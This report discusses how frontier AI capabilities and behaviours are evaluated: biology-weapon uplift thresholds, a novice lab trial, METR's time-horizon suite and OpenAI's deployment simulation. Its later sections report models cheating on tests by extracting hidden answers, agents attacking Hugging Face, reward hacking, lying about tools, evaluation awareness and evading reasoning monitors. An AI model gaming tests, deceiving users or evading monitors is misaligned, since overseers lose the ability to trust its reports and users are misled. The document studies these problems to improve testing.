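Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, a decision it called precautionary. It had not shown that the model gave dangerous uplift to people with a basic scientific education, but it could no longer confidently rule this out.

OpenAI reached the same position in July with ChatGPT agent, which it rated High while saying that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. The scores in its system card were mixed. The model did no better than its predecessors on the virology questions. It beat them on the faulty procedures but still scored below the median scientist. On a test of tacit knowledge, no model reached the experts' consensus score of 80%, though all scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score for PhD-level experts.

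OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that had no safeguards. The experts thought it could give substantial uplift, especially to graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. But they found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

OpenAI argued for the High rating on the grounds that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and each new one was slightly better. A company that considers only the size of the latest improvement can cross any threshold without noticing. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who thought releasing the model without the safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends the approach to other developers.

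Precaution hinders useful research, because biologists who work on vaccines need some of the same help as an attacker. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed, practical help on such dual-use topics, and was setting up a separate programme for vetted researchers. A temporary restriction is justified because OpenAI can relax an unnecessary safeguard later, while nobody can undo an attack. But this argument gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts without anyone finding out whether it is needed.

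That August, OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI said that the test results for a later model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, did meet the High threshold. That does not show that the 2025 rating was correct, since the later model had extra training in biology.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

In 2026 Anthropic used two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a known weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists that even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

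Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, though it says it is difficult to be fully confident about this. By June, the tests had little influence on the decision. Anthropic wrote that it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", and described the automated scores as one indicator among several. It has since treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 too. The burden of proof has reversed since the early tests, when a model counted as safe until it scored well. No score on the existing tests now seems likely to persuade the company to remove the safeguards.

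The judgment on CB-2 was closer. The best evidence that Mythos 5 had reached it came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the six teams included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one, which suggests the model made up for the missing expertise. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

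Six teams is a small sample, however. If all six had been equally good, teams without a specialist would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. All the teams had the model, so the exercise can't show how much they would have differed without it. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five teams for its next model, the specialists did slightly better, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The graders still could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists.

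Anthropic concluded that neither model had reached CB-2, but called the June decision much less clear than earlier ones. Its main reasons were that Mythos 5 rarely produced new ideas and showed poor strategic judgment. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. Despite its conclusion, it restricted the generally available version's help with advanced biology.

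The wording of the threshold had also changed. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company documents, reports that the earlier wording described helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but the company also thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances, which sounds closer to the old wording than the new. A developer that redefines a threshold as its models approach it should at least say how its latest model would have done under the old wording.

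### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The trials described so far ended in written plans. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested what people could do in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the software filters that normally block dangerous answers.

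The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks that together simulated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

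Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the number of people who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus. Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, a difference that chance easily explains. The table shows how far these results were from what people had expected.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
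|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the main result is weak evidence. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The researchers therefore ran an analysis they had not planned in advance, combining the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have lowered the chance of success somewhat or raised it considerably, but they probably did not triple it.

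Other results also point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the others succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group did better on 21. If the models help people get further through a task without finishing it, a longer trial might have shown a larger difference.

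### What the trial means for the earlier tests

Hong and colleagues chose these models partly because they did well on the virology test and on questions about laboratory procedures. A high score on such tests therefore does not mean that a novice using the model can do the laboratory work. One likely reason is that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

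The trial also showed that the researchers had misjudged which steps novices would find hard. They had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expected. A developer could use findings like these to shift its tests towards the steps where novices get stuck, without waiting for an attack.

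They don't settle how much uplift 2026 models give. The trial's last session was in August 2025, and the paper appeared 180 days later. Judging by their test scores, newer models make fewer of the errors that held participants back. People are also getting better at using them. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to look at. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, particularly if someone adds better tools to the models. But the trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project, so completing the core tasks was easier than a real attempt would be.

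### Can anyone check these tests?

The objection that an anticipatory test has no outcome to check it against largely holds for biological weapons, and years without an attack will not help much. If safeguards cut the yearly chance of an attack from a hypothetical 1% to 0.1%, the chance of a year without an attack would rise only from 99% to 99.9%, so one such year would be almost no evidence about whether the safeguards work.

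The lack of outcomes also makes it harder to notice when a test rewards whatever is easy to score. For example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of the company's planning tasks, below both the 0.80 it considers notable and an earlier model's 0.81. Anthropic did not think the new model was less capable. Its answers were shorter and left out small steps that earned points under the marking scheme.

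The test involving DNA suppliers has a more serious problem. Anthropic plans to drop it because it increasingly doubts that checking a design with software indicates whether the design would work biologically. This is a useful kind of revision, and no incident prompted it.

Easy measures can miss danger as well as exaggerate it, so testers can't simply discount them. Anthropic discounts strong test scores because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks, and the laboratory trial supports this. But when the biosecurity group SecureBio tried ChatGPT agent on a sample of its virology questions, the model did about as well as o3. Two virologists then spent about ten hours probing it by hand. OpenAI reports that they found it better than earlier models at finding obscure publications and handling complicated requests in one go, which made the path to harm clearer. The virology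 scores had not revealed those abilities.

Defenders of anticipatory testing can reply that a test can be checked without waiting for an attack. A test score is supposed to predict how much a model helps a novice, and a trial can measure that help directly. The laboratory trial did so and found the prediction too pessimistic, at least for the models of 2025. This answers much of the objection, but it does not show how often a person with the necessary skills would attempt an attack, or how long they would persist. OpenAI's analysis assumes an attacker who keeps using a model for weeks or months, while the trial's participants were paid volunteers who could not work on the tasks outside their sessions.

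Trials also have to leave out what is dangerous or impractical to measure, so they reduce the bias towards easy measures but don't remove it. Outsiders can check only what developers publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that every developer's report it examined was weak on examples of test material and on the exact testing conditions. Developers have good reasons to keep some questions secret, but fewer reasons to withhold how many attempts a model had or which tools it could use.

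A single trial can show that scores overstated how much one generation of models helped novices, but not how quickly that help grows as scores rise. To measure that growth, researchers would have to repeat the same laboratory tasks with newer models and a fresh group of novices each time.

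## METR's task suite: tests that models outgrew

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests how well AI models work on their own. Its main test uses software tasks, which are much easier to repeat with each new generation of models than an eight-week laboratory trial. The results form a trend that anyone can extend to estimate when models will outgrow the test. METR knew that models were about to outgrow it and still ran short of difficult tasks in the spring of 2026.

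### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses estimates. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The curve has this form:

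P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The 50% chance is an average over tasks of that length, and a model may reliably succeed at some and fail at others. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unsupervised, and models usually finish several times faster than people do. The human times also come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

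METR has used the horizon to judge whether a model could automate AI research, or copy itself and keep running outside human control. In late 2025 it put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and considered the model a low-risk step up from GPT-5. A model that usually fails at a day's programming is unlikely to carry out a research project that takes a skilled team months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that this reasoning, like that behind the early biology tests, fails once the suite is saturated.

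### Two revisions in early 2026

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. METR mostly changed or dropped tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of these.

The extra tasks made the estimates more precise. The upper end of the range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. All 73 new tasks already existed in HCAST, a collection METR had used for the original suite, and had passed its quality checks since then. Few of them were long enough to raise the limit of what the suite could measure, and only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR called the expanded suite "nearly saturated" in its progress report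 for February.

In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less.

### Where the measurements broke down

The estimates became less precise before models reached the ceiling. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. It tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a range of 8.5 to 55. When it added that result to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

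A different problem arose in June, when METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

Sol's score depended on how METR counted these attempts. Counting them as failures, METR's usual rule, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, according to R&D World. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that this range is so wide partly because METR lost results from some of its most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

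The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the pace of recent years. METR's usual rule makes sense for a capability score, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the model might still be able to do it, so 11.3 hours is a poor upper limit on what Sol could do. To fix this, METR would have to close the loopholes as well as add longer tasks. Models may go far to find new loopholes. During an OpenAI test that July, agents attacked the company Hugging Face, an incident METR later investigated.

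### Working out when to start

The time left before models reach a suite's ceiling is

T = D × log₂(C/h)

where D is the doubling time, C is the ceiling and h is the best model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, and the ceiling was 16 hours, or 960 minutes. The model was therefore 1.58 doublings short. In January METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which gives 141 days and a date in mid-April 2026. METR had Mythos Preview's result slightly before that.

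If a new suite takes six months to build and the horizon doubles every 89 days, the horizon grows about fourfold in that time. Work therefore had to start when the best model's horizon was near 230 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was close to that at 214 minutes.

Six months may be optimistic. METR was already working on more long tasks in January 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) did not present its next set of results until 20 November, 295 days later. Some of that time presumably went into running models, not writing tasks. If the full 295 days is the right figure, work on new tasks had to start when models' time horizon was about 96 minutes. Claude Opus 4 was slightly past that level when it came out in May 2025, two months after METR published its first time-horizon paper.

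Good tasks are slow and expensive to make. One of that first paper's authors wrote, in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, that the team had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. Timing people is a large part of the cost. If three people each spend 40 hours on a task at $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed elsewhere, timing that task costs $18,000, and more if any of them fail.

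### Why a careful planner would have been late

The 89-day doubling time was not available in August 2025. METR's published figure that year was 207 days. At that rate, time horizons would have grown from GPT-5's 214 minutes to 16 hours by late October 2026. A planner who allowed six months to build new tasks would have started in late April 2026, after METR had tested Mythos Preview.

Even this planner is using hindsight, because METR estimated GPT-5's score at 138 minutes in 2025 and raised it to 214 only in January 2026. The table gives the dates for different combinations, counted from GPT-5's release.

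| GPT-5's horizon | Doubling time | Models reach 16 hours | Latest start for a six-month build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 minutes | 207 days | March 2027 | September 2026 |
| 138 minutes | 4 months | July 2026 | January 2026 |
| 214 minutes | 207 days | October 2026 | April 2026 |
| 214 minutes | 89 days | February 2026 | August 2025 |

Only planning with the figures in the last row would have produced a new suite by March 2026, and nobody had either figure in August 2025. The second row uses the most alarming evidence available then. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had noted in July that growth might have sped up to a doubling every four months in 2024. A planner who used that rate would have been about four months late, and one who used the long-run average would have been a year late.

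### How large a margin to leave

The general rule is to start when the time to the ceiling equals the building time plus a margin for error in the trend:

D × log₂(C/h) = B + M

B is the building time and M is the margin. The formula uses a logarithm, which reduces the effect of errors in the current score. A 20% error, equal to the largest change in the March correction, moves the date by 29 days at an 89-day doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that a systematic error in them could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. That would move the date by about 107 days.

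An error in the doubling time shifts the date more when the ceiling is far away. For GPT-5, shortening the doubling time from 207 days to 89 brings the date forward by 255 days. Changing the tasks in METR's January revision cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, a larger change than the shifts of less than 10% that ErnestScribbler found in every variation of the analysis. The choice of starting year makes an even larger difference. With the new suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024.

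Part of the recent speed may come from the scale itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model can cross that range with a small improvement. The best models crossed it in 2023 and 2024, so a trend fitted to those years may exaggerate how fast they would go from four hours to sixteen.

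However, growth may be speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes an investigation of Anthropic's research that METR reported on in November 2026. Scores for Anthropic's models on a general capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The index is not METR's time horizon, but its faster rise suggests that a planner who assumed a constant rate in late 2025 would have underestimated growth.

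Given this much disagreement, it seems wisest to plan around the fastest doubling time that the evidence reasonably supports. If the trend is slower, the new tasks will sit unused for a few months. If testers start late, they won't be able to tell how capable the newest models are, and those are the models they most need to assess. A planner who wants a precise score should also set the ceiling below the length of the longest tasks. Using eight hours instead of 16 makes the date one doubling time earlier.

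### Keeping old scores comparable

The January revision shows that changing the tasks can badly disrupt comparison with earlier scores. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, which is hard to avoid without a strict rule for choosing tasks.

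METR limited the damage by re-running 14 of the 33 models it had scored on the old suite. It left out the rest because they were no longer publicly available, needed different software, or had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. For the oldest models, it joined the old scores to the new ones, so its trend since 2019 still relies partly on the old suite. It also kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, though it revised some of them.

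METR changed its testing software at the same time as its tasks, so it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software to separate the two effects. OpenAI's o3 scored 116 minutes with one and 119 with the other, and the other two models' scores also barely changed, so most of the change in scores came from the tasks. Testers who plan to revise a suite could make such comparisons easier by re-running important models before their developers withdraw them.

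### The new suite and its limits

The November 2026 update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, and building a suite still takes six months, METR should start on the next one when models reach about a third of the longest time horizon the updated suite can measure.

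Models can't yet design new tests for METR. In one of the new tasks, METR asked them to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgment, which METR's older suite mostly didn't test because it included only tasks that software could score.

Another way to avoid a ceiling is to remove the pass mark. In July METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. A model can always make training a little faster, so the score has no fixed maximum. But METR tried the measure on only one project and calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

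Critics doubt that either longer tasks or better statistics will make the time horizon meaningful. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. For example, the tasks involve no other agents, and few penalize mistakes. OpenAI's internal data support the objection. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On these tasks the 50% horizon is at most a few hours, far short of a working week.

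Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80% success, a projection of METR's trend exceeds OpenAI's results by a factor of 33. Some of that gap probably comes from whose time is counted. Naam notes that an expert may work up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR times, which could reduce the factor to about three. His comparison also uses a projected horizon, not one METR measured.

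The objection is stronger against using the chart to predict when AI will replace researchers than against using it to rule out danger, where a test that makes models look too capable errs on the safe side. Breaking into a computer or copying a model to a new server is also more like METR's tasks than most research is, because it's easy to check whether the attempt worked.

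## OpenAI's Deployment Simulation: testing a new model on recent conversations

Testers can use METR's trend to tell when a suite will soon be too easy, but not to predict how often a new model will mislead or flatter its users. The difficult test sets that OpenAI wrote after ChatGPT's failures in 2025 don't predict this well either, because the company chose prompts that had already led to bad responses. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published on 16 June, describes another approach. The company takes recent conversations between its current model and real users, and has the next model continue them. This requires only a record of how people already use ChatGPT, not an incident or a threat scenario.

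### How the method works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. They pick users' messages at random from recent conversations and keep each conversation up to and including that message. They delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. The candidate model, which OpenAI is considering for release, writes a new reply.
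3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, another AI model grades the replies using fixed instructions. The share of bad replies is the forecast for real use.
5. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

If k of n replies show a behaviour, the forecast is (k + ½)/(n + 1). The added half prevents a forecast of zero when a behaviour never appears in the sample. The researchers measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the actual rate by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5.

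The fifth step provides an outcome to check the test against, which tests for biological weapons lack. This outcome is available quickly, since the researchers measured GPT-5.4's real behaviour from 7 to 21 days after its release. The method could also shorten the revision lag, because when the audit finds a new kind of misbehaviour, the researchers already have the conversations and only need to write and check the grading instructions. Williams and colleagues say the forecasts can inform the decision to release a model, but they don't specify a rate that would block release.

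### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in the "Thinking" versions that reason before answering. OpenAI removed identifying details and included only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which don't appear in a user's history. People may well choose temporary chats for their most private subjects, so the sample could under-represent those subjects.

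On 6 March, before GPT-5.4 was released, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 of its behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed reply, such as harassment or encouraging emotional reliance, and most of the other nine were forms of deception. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and revised the forecasts on 20 April. This was a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results, but too late to influence the release.

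The median error across all the forecasts, including retrospective ones for earlier models, was a factor of 1.5. OpenAI says the largest errors can be roughly ten times that. The table shows seven of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, including the best and the worst, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
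| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Stating facts it believes are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

The simplest alternative is to assume that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it did not do better overall on the score the researchers had registered, which in practice gives common behaviours more weight. It did better on behaviours whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate for eight out of 11.

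The simulation's wrong prediction about emotional reliance is worrying. It predicted a slight fall in the rate between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the rate more than doubled. OpenAI had added this behaviour to its standard tests only the previous October.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. That difference explained most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's. They have since corrected this, but would need to forecast another release to show that the correction worked.

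### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI also compared the simulation with its "Challenging Prompts", sets of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The company uses these in its launch decisions. When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the Challenging Prompts.

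Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. The researchers started with nine kinds of disallowed content that have a hard-prompt set and followed each through three releases, which gave 27 cases. They kept the 13 where the real rate had changed enough. On all 27, the simulation was right 20 times (74%) and the hard prompts were right 16 times (59%).

It makes sense to care most about large changes, but before a release a tester can see only how large a change the simulation predicts, not how large it will be. Judging by the paper's rounded figures, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. That 83% is probably a better guide to how far a tester should trust such a forecast.

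The simulation's lead of five cases came from just two subjects, extremism and violent wrongdoing. On extremism, every model had a perfect score on the hard prompts, so that test couldn't predict a change in either direction. The real rates were also very low. At a rate of 2 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 replies contains about four examples, so a few more or fewer could look like a large change.

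The same data help show how far gains on a difficult test set carry over to ordinary use, which OpenAI's mental-health scores left open. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of bad replies about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero on hard prompts, but only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 in real conversations. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, bad replies involving sexual content became less common on the hard prompts but rose by two-thirds in real use, and the simulation also got the direction of that change wrong.

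The evidence that the simulation predicts exact rates better than the hard prompts do is weaker. The simulation's estimates were closer for six of the nine kinds of content, and the overall difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). But this comparison used hard-prompt estimates that the researchers had corrected for a mistake after seeing the results, so they don't treat it as confirmation. The forecasts made before the release showed no significant advantage over either alternative.

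### Calculator hacking

The table's worst forecast concerns a habit that first appeared in GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The researchers knew of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

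OpenAI lists catching calculator hacking before release among the method's successes, but Williams and colleagues ran this test after GPT-5.1 had been released. They simulated the release and found that their audit would have caught the behavior. They already knew about it, it was common enough to be fairly easy to find, and they call the result limited evidence. Still, a fixed set of tests could not have caught it, because nobody would have thought to write a test for it beforehand. When the researchers later forecast how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing, they predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled.

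### Failures too rare to appear

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a random sample of n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Testers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Yet if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 50 times a week.

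An audit also has to detect a failure when it appears. The researchers assumed theirs would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, this means they can rule out only new kinds that occur at least once in about 35,000 replies. For behaviours already on its list, OpenAI puts the limit of measurement at about one in 200,000 messages.

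Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose the failure that occurs once in ten million happens only in one kind of conversation, which makes up a thousandth of the total. It would occur once in 10,000 conversations of that kind, so a million of them would contain about 100 examples. Dividing the observed rate by 1,000 would give the overall rate. But someone has to know which conversations are risky, and would probably judge that from past failures. For rare and severe harms, OpenAI still relies on tests that people design for the purpose.

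### A new model with old users

Deployment Simulation tests a candidate model before release, using conversations that people had with its predecessor. The predecessor helped to shape those conversations, and if the new model can do something the old one couldn't, few of those people will have asked for it.

OpenAI simulates only one reply, so it doesn't see how a user would react. It could count the first bad reply in a long conversation but would miss what followed. In early experiments, simulating more messages did not noticeably improve the forecasts, though OpenAI thinks the idea deserves more work.

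The method might well have caught the sycophancy in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, because the problem appeared in ordinary conversations within days. But sycophancy is not among the study's 20 behaviours, so the audit would have had to detect it without a specific test for it.

Changes in how people used ChatGPT caused fairly small errors in the study. But the four models were similar products, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Rates also varied while each model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. The researchers suggest using only the latest conversations, which should reduce the problem but can't show how people will use a feature that doesn't exist yet.

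### Whether the model can tell

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that signs of it rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. If a model behaves well only because it has detected the test, a good score is weak evidence of how it will behave with real users.

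Real conversations contain fewer clues that a model is being tested than traditional tests do. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and tests and asked it to pick out the tests. It classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of traditional test sets. Many of the traditional tests were recognizable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

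A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. On tests of whether the model behaves well, 62 to 76% of the records included reasoning about how someone might be grading or supervising it. The rate was 0.12% in real conversations and close to that in simulated ones. This method can miss cases where the model notices a test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning.

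### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files and sends requests to other computers. The files may have changed since the original session. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI therefore has another AI model invent the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used GPT-5.4 for programming, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. If a command didn't depend on anything outside the copied code, the model could run it there and return the real result.

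To measure realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated ending of the same session and asked which was real. Without the extra material, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate was 49.5%, about the same as guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions this way, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones. OpenAI learned before releasing GPT-5.5 that it did worse in most categories.

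GPT-5.4 was judging simulations of its own generation's work, and a stronger model might notice more. OpenAI raised this problem on 3 December 2026 in *How we measure alignment*. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company said each generation is better at detecting tests, and a setting realistic enough for one may look artificial to the next. A model can detect even a replay of a real conversation if the simulated tools contradict one another. The near-identical 5.4% and 5.1% therefore apply only to GPT-5.2 in ordinary chats, and OpenAI would need to repeat the comparison for each new model.

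The newest models make that more urgent. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Several graders in Deployment Simulation depend on that reasoning. For instance, they can tell that a model is stating something it believes is false only if its reasoning shows what it believes.

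### Awareness can distort scores in either direction

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models at OpenAI behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points according to Infobae. People usually worry about the reverse, that a model will behave better when it knows someone is testing it.

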